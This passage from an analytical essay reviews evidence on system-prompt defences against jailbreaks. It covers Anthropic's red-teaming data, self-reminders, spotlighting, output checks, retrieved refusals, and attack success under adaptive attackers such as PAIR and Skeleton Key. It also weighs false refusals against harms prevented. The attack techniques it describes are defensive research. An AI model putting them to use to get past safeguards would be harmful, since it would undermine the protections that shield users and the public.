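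The table gives the margins at 35%, first assuming that attacks are independent, then allowing for the rating errors described above, and finally using a standard error three times as large, for reasons related to the workers.

| 95% margin, in percentage points | Independent attacks | With rating errors | Standard error tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 3.4 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 13 billion | 2.7 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
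| 52 billion | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.7 |

A prompt that halved the 35% success rate would lower it by 17.5 points, far outside any of these margins, but a drop from 35% to 33% could easily have gone unnoticed at every size. Whether a reduction that small is worth having depends on the prompt's drawbacks, but it would be much smaller than the toxicity results had led people to expect.

A strong effect is also unlikely to have been hidden by the number of chances each attacker had. Many chances can produce a high overall success rate even when a defence works well on each one, but each conversation had only eight replies, two in each of four turns. If one bad reply is enough for success and the replies are independent, an overall rate of 35% corresponds to a 5.2% chance per reply. Halving that chance would lower the overall rate to 19%, which the experiment would have detected.

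### Fifty workers and most of the attacks

The attacks were not independent, because about 50 workers made about 80% of them, an average of over 600 each. Workers also differed a good deal in skill. Ganguli and colleagues describe some who used a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and changed only the blanks, which made sense because they were paid per conversation. Six hundred attacks like that contain much less information than six hundred from different people.

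Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct the standard error of an average when results come in groups. With s for the result of one attack, s̄ for the average over all n attacks and c for the worker, the corrected value is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)

The added term takes every two attacks by the same worker and multiplies their results, measured relative to the average. If a worker does consistently better or worse than average, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In a reading-comprehension test that Miller analysed, where many questions share a passage, the correction roughly tripled the standard error. The last column of the table uses that factor of three, though nobody knows whether it is right for the red-teaming data.

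A margin of error calculated for one model's average could be much too high for a comparison between two models, because differences in workers' skill can cancel out. If one worker succeeds 60% of the time and another 10%, but both divide their attacks between the plain and prompted models in the same proportions, neither model faces a larger share of the better attacker's attempts. The difference between the models may then be nearly as precise as the simple formula implies. If the better attacker spends most of the time on one model, the comparison is much less reliable. In the most extreme case, where each of 50 workers faces only one version and always gets the same result, the margin would be about 26 points and the experiment would show almost nothing.

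Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how the random assignment worked. Ganguli and colleagues say that they assigned workers to models at random, but this could mean once per worker, once per set of five conversations or once per conversation. They were aware of the problem and checked for it with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each worker a separate baseline. For attack i by worker j it has roughly the form

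yᵢⱼ = uⱼ + β₁ · intentᵢ + β₂ · platformⱼ + γ(version, size) + εᵢⱼ

Here y is the worker's rating or the harmlessness score, and u is the worker's general ability. Intent is the harmlessness score of the plan the worker wrote beforehand, platform indicates whether the worker came from Mechanical Turk or Upwork, and γ is the effect of each combination of version and size. The main results held.

This is a good but incomplete reply to the worry that one version faced better attackers. A separate baseline accounts for workers who are better against every model, but not for workers whose favourite method suits one version. The intent score also came from the preference model, which, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, was trained to score an assistant's replies rather than an attacker's plans.

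Topic counts from Harandizadeh and colleagues suggest that the attacks were uneven across models. Among attacks in their three main groups, requests for private or dangerous information made up 10.0% of those on the prompted models and 2.5% of those on the plain ones. With so many attacks, independent random assignment would hardly ever produce such a gap. A few prolific workers who favoured one topic might have produced it. The models' replies might have too, because the clustering program sorted whole conversations, not just the workers' messages.

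The gap in topics probably had little effect on the comparison. If attacks on each topic succeeded equally often against both versions, at that topic's average rate over the whole dataset, the different mix of topics would make attacks on the prompted models succeed about 0.6 points less often than attacks on the plain ones. That difference is well within the margin, and it would make the prompt look slightly better than it is.

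Harandizadeh and colleagues studied how preference models rate different kinds of risk, so they did not compare attackers' success against plain and prompted models. No one seems to have published a reanalysis that does. It would not take long, because the released data include an anonymous number for each worker, along with the model, its size and the rating. An analyst could compute the difference between plain and prompted models for each worker and how much it varies between workers. This would give a margin of error that accounts for clustering by worker, instead of a guess about its effect.

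### Crowdworkers and more skilled attackers

An average over many attackers can also understate what a determined person would achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defended models, warns that the average success rate in open competitions can be misleadingly low because most attempts may come from inexperienced people or from people who repeatedly submit the same thing. Ganguli and colleagues found some evidence of this when they themselves attacked the models. They succeeded with kinds of attack that do not appear in the released data, including a role-playing attack on the RLHF model.

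The task's wording probably influenced the success rate too. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote them to target different harms. They gave the 45 sets of instructions to a language model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. The numbers don't transfer to the crowdworkers, because the attackers were programs and the targets were newer models, but it would be unwise to treat 35% as a fixed property of Anthropic's models.

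Neither point is a strong reason to think the prompt works. Workers had the same instructions whichever model they faced, so the wording should have moved both success rates in the same direction. It would bias the comparison only if it happened to suit attacks on one version. The workers' skill would have mattered more if the prompt had stopped them, because experts might still have known ways round it. But if people in a hurry, many of them using simple or repetitive requests, did as well against fourteen polite conversations as against one, an expert could start with the same requests and should find the extra thirteen no more of an obstacle.

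## The case that a prompt is a partial defence worth its cost

A defence that some attackers can get past may still be worth having if it takes little effort to add and makes attacks fail more often. Nearly all the evidence for this view concerns instruction prompts on safety-trained models. These prompts tell a model to do what it has already been trained to do, rather than showing a plain model how to behave. We can't infer from these results what Anthropic's fourteen conversations did for a plain model, but the results do show whether text placed around an attacker's words can help at all.

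A developer can add a prompt to a finished model in minutes, with no training and no access to the weights. This matters most to companies that run someone else's model. Microsoft reports in its model catalogue page *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* that xAI's Grok 4.1 did worse on safety and jailbreak tests than comparable models Microsoft offered. Microsoft therefore runs Grok 4.1 with a safety prompt that customers can't turn off.

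### A forty-word reminder

The best-known prompt of this kind is the self-reminder, from Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. It adds a total of about forty words before and after the user's message, with instructions to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. The researchers combined 58 published jailbreaks with ten harmful tasks, such as writing fake news or malicious software, and ran the resulting 580 attacks five times on each model.

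| Attack success rate | No reminder | With reminder | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

Vicuna is a version of Llama whose developers trained it for conversation with no emphasis on human values. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if the model already has such values. That is plausible, but it depends on measuring the effect as a proportion. In percentage points, Vicuna gained more from the reminder than Llama 2 did (17 against 9).

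The starting rate for ChatGPT is higher than a typical jailbreak would achieve because the researchers kept only jailbreaks that had worked on it more than 20% of the time. The reminder generally withstood two attacks they wrote to counter it, but they didn't revise those attacks in response to ChatGPT's answers. The reminder was much less effective against a multi-step attack that tried to extract email addresses, lowering its success rate only from 93% to 80%.

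### One attempt and ten

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested similar prompts against an attacker that could try again. They tested two small safety-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set. In the static test, each model received one fixed prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote its own prompt for each behaviour and revised it based on the reply, stopping at the first success or after ten attempts. The same classifier judged the answers in both tests.

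The researchers compared three defences with a plain assistant prompt. The first added a self-reminder after the user's message. The second, spotlighting, put markers around the user's message and told the model to treat everything inside them as data rather than instructions. The third, a layered defence, combined both and added an output check, in which the model reread its answer in a fresh context and replaced it with a refusal if it classified the answer as harmful.

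| Attack success rate | Qwen, one fixed attempt | Qwen, up to ten adaptive | Llama, one fixed attempt | Llama, up to ten adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Every defence looks much worse when the attacker has ten attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues write that the static test overstates protection on Qwen roughly threefold, but that figure describes how far the success rates rose, and the undefended model's rate rose too. The reminder lowered the success rate by slightly more percentage points against the adaptive attacker (14.0) than in the static test (10.7). Its proportional reduction in successes fell from 31% to 19% on Qwen but hardly changed on Llama, at 63% and 66%. Spotlighting's proportional reduction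 on Llama fell by about half. The two prompts had performed equally well on Llama in the static test, so a developer relying on those results could have picked the one that the adaptive attacker beat twice as often.

Chance is unlikely to explain the reminder's advantage on Qwen. The standard error of the difference is

√[ 0.743 × 0.257/300 + 0.603 × 0.397/300 ] = 3.8 percentage points

which gives a 95% margin of about 7 points around the difference of 14. The true margin is probably a little narrower, since both runs used the same behaviours and the formula treats them as separate samples. So some protection remains after ten attempts, though it could be as little as 7 points.

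More of the prompt's advantage remains after ten attempts than the static rates suggest. If every attempt on Qwen succeeded independently at the static rate, at least one of ten would succeed for 98% of behaviours without a defence (1 − 0.66¹⁰) and 93% with the reminder, a gap of five points. The measured rates were far lower, at 74% and 60%, but the gap was 14 points. The rates were probably lower because behaviours differ in difficulty, though an attacker who keeps returning to the same failed idea would produce a similar pattern.

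By a rough extrapolation from the reminder's two success rates on Qwen, an attacker would need about 33 attempts to reach the 74% that ten attempts achieved without it. This estimate assumes that each behaviour has its own fixed chance of being elicited per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A reminder that makes an attack take about three times as long can fairly be called a partial defence, but the attack would still need little time or hardware. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per behaviour on a single consumer graphics card, so the reminder might add another ten minutes per behaviour.

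Bayoumi and colleagues placed the reminder only after the message, which Xie and colleagues had found to be the least effective placement on ChatGPT. The original version, with a reminder on both sides of the message, protected ChatGPT best and might have done better here too. However, some of the gain against fixed attacks on Llama may have little to do with safety instructions. Three other defences that Bayoumi and colleagues tried mostly rearrange the input with fake deletions or fake completed answers. They did nothing for Qwen, but cut attack success on Llama from 21.7% to between 12.3% and 16.3%. Disrupting the wording of a fixed attack seems to have helped by itself, which should matter less against an attacker who writes new prompts for the defended model.

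### What harmless users lose

A prompt that makes a model more careful can also make it refuse ordinary requests. Bayoumi and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| False refusal rate | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Layered defence | 19.6% | 25.6% |

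The same reminder barely raised false refusals on Qwen but nearly tripled them on Llama, the model it protected best. Some of the protection on Llama may therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds, rather than from identifying harmful ones more accurately.

Bayoumi and colleagues also calculate how far each defence lowers adaptive attack success for every percentage point it adds to false refusals. On Qwen, the fall is 11.7 points for the reminder, 6.3 for spotlighting and 2.9 for the layered defence. They conclude that each further gain in robustness adds more false refusals than the last. But the reminder's 1.2-point rise in false refusals on Qwen amounts to three prompts out of 250, which could be chance. On Llama, the figures are 2.1 for the reminder, 2.9 for spotlighting and 2.0 for the layered defence, so the reminder's advantage on Qwen can't be assumed to carry over to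 another model.

They argue that the layered defence does not work simply by refusing more, because refusals of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts hardly changed. This is not very convincing, because the models already refused 88.5% and 96.5% of those prompts without a defence, which left little room for an increase. Refusals of safe prompts did rise, by 10 and 18 points.

XSTest deliberately uses prompts that invite mistakes, so real users would see far fewer false refusals. But harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small increase in the false refusal rate can add up. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, the safe rate was 2.2 points higher with the consumer system prompt, and the false refusal rate was 0.38 points higher. Suppose that the prompt caused both changes, that the rates hold for all traffic and that one request in a thousand is harmful. In a million requests,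 the prompt would then prevent 22 harmful answers and cause about 3,800 false refusals, or roughly 170 for each harmful answer prevented. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the ratio would be about 17. That trade might be worth making to prevent instructions that could get someone killed, but probably not to prevent rude jokes.

Xie and colleagues also tested for side effects on twelve standard language tasks, such as translation and summarising. Most scores barely changed, and the largest fall was about four points, on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. None of the tasks includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the tests would have missed the kind of side effect that appeared on Llama.

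Longer prompts also cost more to run. A forty-word reminder adds almost nothing to the computing bill, but Anthropic's HHH prompt is more than a hundred times as long. A few-shot prompt would have to protect better than a reminder to justify the extra expense, and the 2022 experiment showed no sign that the HHH prompt did.

### Developers' own figures

Companies that sell language models can measure what their prompts do by running the same attacks with and without them, but they seldom publish both results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that putting the company's refusal policy in the system prompt made Grok 4 refuse far more harmful requests, and that a warning about jailbreaks "greatly reduces the attack success rate". With these safeguards, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests under jailbreak attack. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) repeats the claim with similar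 rates. Neither document gives the attack success rate without the prompt, so outsiders can't calculate its effect.

The low rates also covered less than they appeared to, because xAI's earlier refusal tests had mistakenly used only the English prompts, although the company had described them as multilingual. xAI admitted this in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). By then it was crediting safety training for the model's resistance to attack, as it does again in the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports 0.73% compliance under attack with all safeguards in place, but again gives no comparison with and without a prompt.

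xAI did publish one such comparison for honesty. On a test that pressures models to lie, instructions to be truthful cut Grok 4 Fast's rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned before answering, but only from 63% to 54% when it did not. If the same holds for harmful requests, an instruction prompt protects a model better when the model has a chance to think about it. That would fit xAI's observation that Grok 4 explicitly reasons about the refusal policy, but honesty under pressure is a different problem from resisting an attacker.

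SplxAI, an outside company that sells a tool for strengthening prompts, gave Grok 4 a security score of 0.30 without a system prompt, compared with 33.78 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and called Grok 4 "really easy to jailbreak". It then tested Grok 4 with a basic prompt and with one that its own tool had strengthened. The tool rewrites the prompt after each failure and repeats the test until the model resists the original attacks. A good final score therefore shows that the prompt works against those attacks, but is little evidence that it would work against new ones.

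Anthropic has published the clearest figures, from a test of its programming assistant, Claude Code. The test has 49 malicious requests, such as help with creating malware, and 61 that are harmless or have legitimate uses, such as scanning a network for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times, then repeated the test with extra instructions in the system prompt and, whenever the model opened a file, a reminder to consider whether the file was malicious.

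| | Malicious requests refused: without, with prompts | Legitimate requests completed: without, with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2%, 99.6% | 91.8%, 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8%, 97.4% | 93.1%, 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1%, 95.1% | 96.6%, 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4%, 96.7% | 84.9%, 86.1% |

Here the prompts reduced both harm and false refusals for all four models. An earlier test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* suggests why. The largest gain, from 52% to 96% refused, came on requests that looked routine but involved a file containing malicious code. The file reminder specified where to look for a problem, and the system prompt described how to recognise defensive work. Such information can help a model both refuse harmful requests and accept legitimate ones, whereas a general instruction to be responsible may only make it more cautious.

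These are still fixed requests, and most aren't written to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the safety instructions in its consumer system prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in conversations of several turns as well as in single replies.

Anthropic also uses prompts as a quick fix. In June 2026, it found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and needed improvement in parts of child safety. It largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt while it worked on changes to training for later models. A partly effective prompt can be valuable in the months before a better fix is ready.

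### Adding a check on the answer

Supporters of partial defences usually recommend using several at once. If a prompt lets through a fraction a of attacks, and a separate check lets through a fraction b of the attacks that get past the prompt, then a fraction a × b gets past both. The benefit depends on b being low, which is more likely if the two defences fail for different reasons.

Two defensive prompts tend to fail for the same reason, because each relies on the model to keep obeying an instruction while it reads the attacker's text. When the adaptive attacker obtained a behaviour from Qwen despite spotlighting, it also obtained that behaviour despite the reminder 73% of the time. If the two defences failed independently, the overlap would be about 60%. Two runs against the same defence would probably overlap by only about 80%, since a quarter of outcomes changed when Bayoumi and colleagues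 repeated their attacks, so the two prompts behaved almost like one. In the static test, adding the reminder to spotlighting cut the attack success rate only from 20.3% to 18.3%.

The output check did more, cutting that 18.3% to 9.7% on Qwen, and 6.0% to 4.0% on Llama. It reads the answer without the attacker's message, so the attacker has no direct way to influence it. It caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, which suggests that a developer might get much of the benefit with fewer false refusals by keeping the check and trimming the prompt, though Bayoumi and colleagues did not test the check by itself. The check is limited by how well the model recognises harm in its own answers, and against the adaptive attacker the whole layered defence still failed for 45% of behaviours on Qwen. On Llama, the layered defence's advantage over the reminder alone could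 have been due to chance.

To save money, the first version of the layered defence used the protective prompts only on messages that a classifier flagged as risky. But the classifier wrongly passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

Separate checks can still reduce an attacker's success over many more attempts. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker that hides instructions in material the agent reads and refines them over up to 200 attempts. Anthropic then added safeguards, mainly classifiers that look for such instructions. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, these cut Shade's success rate from 31.6% to 1.7% on one attempt, and from 87.5% to 25.0% over 200.

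In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues accept that defences working through the model itself are useful as one layer among several, but argue that a defence that fails increasingly often under repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". They prefer an ordinary program outside the model that checks each action against fixed rules. In their test, one such program cut the success rate of attacks on a Qwen-based agent from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get round it did no better. This approach works for actions such as sending money, but it offers little help when the harm is in the text of an answer, which is the kind of harm a few-shot prompt is supposed to prevent.

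### Whether a weak attacker flatters the prompt

The attacker, Mistral-7B, is a small model by current standards. It had ten attempts at most, and could see only its last six and the first 500 characters of each reply. Bayoumi and colleagues accept that their success rates are lower bounds. A better attacker would raise all of them, and if it obtained nearly every behaviour from both the defended and the undefended model, the reminder's 14-point advantage would disappear.

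Some evidence suggests that this attacker was not very good at adapting. On a sample of 100 behaviours, the researchers hid Qwen's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. It still obtained 70 behaviours from the undefended model and 41 from the model with the layered defence, compared with 72 and 48 when it could read the replies. The fixed prompts had obtained 33 and 11, so most of the attacker's gain over them came from trying again. Bayoumi and colleagues infer that making refusals less informative would do little to stop attackers, but that may be true only of attackers who learn little from what they read. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out a real gain of fifteen points from reading the replies when the layered defence is in place.

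The objection holds for skilled attackers, who have got past spotlighting more than 95% of the time in other tests. It is weaker if most people who misuse a chatbot try a few things and leave. Against them, a prompt that removes a fifth or two thirds of successes prevents real harm. Each scam or abusive message it prevents reduces the total harm, but with information that could help someone build a weapon, a single success may be enough to cause serious harm.

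Attackers can also share what they find. When Bayoumi and colleagues replayed the attacks that had worked on a defended Qwen, only 7% worked on Llama behind the same defence, so a successful attack doesn't easily carry over to a different model. But anyone using the same model with the same prompt could copy it. Until the developer changed the prompt, only the first attacker would have to spend a few minutes on the extra attempts that the reminder makes necessary.

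## Does it matter what the examples show?

Anthropic's 2021 prompt contained fourteen helpful conversations and no refusals. It may have failed against human attackers in 2022 because it lacked refusals, in which case a developer could fix it by writing different examples. Or it may have failed because a few examples can't outweigh what an attacker types afterwards, in which case better examples won't help much. Later studies give some support to the first explanation. But nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 experiment with refusals in the prompt, and most of the later work used safety-trained models, which refuse most harmful requests even without examples.

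### Safe replies on plain models

Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this directly on plain models, in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*. They had a pool of about 42,000 short conversations in which one person says something harmful or offensive and the other pushes back. For each test message, they used a search program to pick up to ten conversations on similar subjects, which they put before the message. They tested the plain models OPT and LLaMA, as well as Vicuna.

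On DiaSafety, a set of about 1,000 messages that tend to provoke unsafe replies, an automatic classifier judged 57.8% of OPT-6.7B's replies safe with no examples in the prompt and 77.6% with ten. Training the same model on safe replies gave 74.2%. The best method tested, which trains the model to avoid toxic words as it writes, gave 79.8%.

Meade and colleagues then replaced the safe replies with everyday conversations, which generally improved safety by less. The content of the examples therefore made a difference when the plain models stayed the same. The 2022 experiment did not make this comparison.

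Choosing examples to match the message mattered less consistently. It beat random choice when the test messages came from the same collection as the examples, but on DiaSafety one of the search methods did not clearly do so. A pool of only ten conversations still reduced toxicity substantially. A ten-example prompt uses that whole pool, so it was in effect a fixed few-shot prompt.

The researchers also swapped the safe replies around, so that each could follow a remark from a different conversation, and this did not weaken the defence. Shuffling all the remarks and replies, so that an offensive remark could appear in place of a safe reply, weakened it most. The models seem to have picked up the second speaker's manner without learning which reply suits which remark, as we would expect from the log-odds account.

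People compared replies that OPT-30B wrote with and without examples in its prompt. On messages from the collection that supplied the examples, they found the replies with examples more considerate (71% to 9%, the rest ties) but slightly less engaging (35% to 46%). On DiaSafety, they preferred the replies with examples on both counts.

This study measured toxicity on fixed inputs, though, where the HHH prompt had already done well. It shows that safe examples lower toxicity on those inputs more than ordinary examples, which also lower it. Lin and colleagues and Azmat and colleagues gave plain models prompts that did contain refusals of harmful requests, but each prompt came with a written instruction, so their results don't show the effect of the refusals alone either.

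### One or two refusals on safety-trained models

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, tested example refusals without an added safety instruction. Before the user's message, they put one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. They tested this on about 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, using two attacks. One appended a string of text the researchers had developed on other models. The other, PAIR, used a language model to rewrite the request over 20 steps.

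| Attack success rate | No defence | Self-reminder | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended text, Vicuna 7B | 60% | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| Appended text, Llama 2 7B chat | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Appended text, Qwen 7B | 35% | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| Appended text, GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 59% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, Llama 2 7B chat | 26% | 25% | 16% | 2% |
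| PAIR, Qwen 7B | 43% | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

Two short examples had a big effect, except against PAIR on Vicuna. Two refusals did at least as well as the self-reminder in every row, although this reminder appeared only in the system prompt, not on both sides of the user's message. The refusals helped much less when an attacker optimised the text against the defended model.

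The examples came from AdvBench too, so they resembled the requests in the test more than a developer's examples would resemble real attacks. The study also had no condition with ordinary examples. Any two polite exchanges might have produced some of the effect, though I would be surprised if they had produced most of it.

Wei and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why so few examples are enough. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful component, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. To bring the expected harmfulness of an answer within ε of the safe component's, it is sufficient to show k refusals, where

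k ≥ (1/Δ) · [ ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε) ]

Δ is a lower bound on how strongly each refusal favours the safe component, measured as a log ratio of probabilities. With the invented values Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, two refusals are enough if λ is 5% and four if it is 95%.

As in the log-odds account, ordinary examples help only to the extent that their tone is evidence of safety. If it isn't, Δ is zero and no number of examples is guaranteed to be enough.

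But the theorem assumes that a user's request is equally likely under both components, so its wording can't shift the balance towards the harmful component. Jailbreaks may work by causing that shift. An attacker can also supply examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests. On Vicuna, adding two example refusals cut the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% when the attacker supplied one example, but only from 87% to 56% when the attacker supplied ten.

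### Refusals that match the attack

In a follow-up, *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the retrieval idea to refusals. Their pool starts with 50,000 harmful requests and refusals, and a search model picks the four most similar to each incoming message. When someone discovers a new attack, the developer adds refusals of requests written in that style. The table averages the results for three safety-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

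| Attack success rate | No defence | Self-reminder | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended text | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Attacker's own 50 examples | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP, another automated rewriter | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key, a published jailbreak | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
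| ReNeLLM, which disguises the request | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Fixed refusals mostly lose their lead over a written reminder here. Retrieved refusals did better against every attack, and the Skeleton Key results suggest this is because seeing a refusal of one disguise does little to help a model spot another. About 41% of Skeleton Key attacks succeeded when the examples were fixed refusals of undisguised requests, and 42.5% when they were fixed refusals of ReNeLLM requests. The rate fell to 20% only when the examples were refusals of Skeleton Key requests.

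The prompt with retrieved refusals also opens with an instruction to answer safely and ethically, so its results don't show the effect of the examples alone. The instruction probably doesn't explain the whole gap on Skeleton Key, since the self-reminder had so little effect. Chen and colleagues had also put 100 examples of each of the last three attacks into the pool before testing. That is a fair model of a developer responding to a known attack, but it provides little evidence of how well the defence would work against the first uses of a new one.

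This may make the system worse for harmless users, because it puts four refusals in front of every message, including requests for recipes. Chen and colleagues found little average change on tests of maths and general knowledge, and Wei and colleagues found little change on general conversation. I expect the damage to show up as refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which neither study measured. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) cites a prompt that might help. It contains a short policy statement, one harmless request that gets a helpful answer and one harmful request that gets a refusal.

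### What ordinary examples teach

An ordinary helpful exchange can be evidence of two different things. It might suggest that the assistant is the pleasant, harmless kind, or simply that the assistant does what people ask. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tried to find out which lesson models draw. They gave safety-trained models 8, 16 or 32 examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, added varying numbers of ordinary exchanges, and then made one of 1,404 new harmful requests. To the results they fitted

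logit P(comply) = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1) + β₂ · log(N_b + 1)

where N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and ordinary examples. A negative β₂ means that ordinary examples make the model less likely to comply with the harmful request.

The effect of ordinary examples depended on the model. β₂ was −0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.20 for Gemma 4 31B. If the logarithms are natural, fourteen ordinary examples would lower the odds of compliance by about 40% on either model. Ordinary examples had no clear effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and raised compliance very slightly on GPT-OSS 20B.

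OLMo's developers also publish versions from earlier in its training. In the version that had only been trained to imitate example answers, β₂ was +0.09, so fourteen ordinary examples would raise the odds of compliance by about 28%. The effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

That early version is the closest this study comes to a plain model, though it still differs from one considerably. Even so, the result gives some support to the suspicion that the HHH prompt made Anthropic's models more likely to help with bad requests. Dai and Patel leave the study of plain models, and of ordinary examples as a defence, to future work.

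They also found that, with equal numbers of both kinds, putting the harmful examples last instead of first raised compliance by about 13 points on OLMo, 19 on Llama and 35 on Gemma. This is a problem for few-shot prompts whatever they contain, because the developer's examples normally come first and the attacker's text comes last. Wei and colleagues suggest that a developer could put the refusals after the conversation instead, but they did not test this.

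### Examples added to a role or task prompt

A developer would probably combine examples with written instructions. A role prompt tells the model what it is, such as a safe assistant, while a task prompt tells it what to do, such as give safe answers. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) compared the two under six kinds of jailbreak, using 1,442 harmful requests. Across ten open safety-trained models, the average share of harmful answers was 26.8% with neither, 26.7% with a task prompt and 15.5% with a role prompt.

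The researchers then added three random examples to the role prompt, taken from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The rate of harmful answers rose in all ten models, to an average of 24.1%, which undid about three quarters of the role prompt's benefit. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 26.4% to 43.0%. The three other models, which are proprietary ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not get worse.

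Examples were more useful when they showed the task at hand. Mou and colleagues also asked models to judge whether an answer was safe, and three handwritten examples of such judgements reduced errors in ten of the thirteen models.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, were more optimistic about role prompts. They gave each kind of prompt either three ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals. All the models were safety-trained, and one, Qwen3-8B-Think, reasons before it answers. The six kinds of attack were fixed, and the harmful requests in this table come from AdvBench.

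| Safe answers under attack | No prompt | Role prompt | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
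| Qwen3-8B-Think | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. For ordinary examples, they report an average gain of 2.0 points with the role prompt and an average loss of 6.6 with the task prompt. These averages cover different models. The gain is averaged over only the three models that improved, which excludes the reasoning model, while the loss includes it. Averaged over every model except the reasoning model, the gain is 1.4 points.

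| Average change, in points | AdvBench, all five models | AdvBench, without the reasoning model | Four test sets, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt + ordinary examples | +0.1 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Role prompt + refusals | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Task prompt + ordinary examples | −6.6 | −7.0 | −3.0 |
| Task prompt + refusals | −8.7 | −6.9 | −4.0 |

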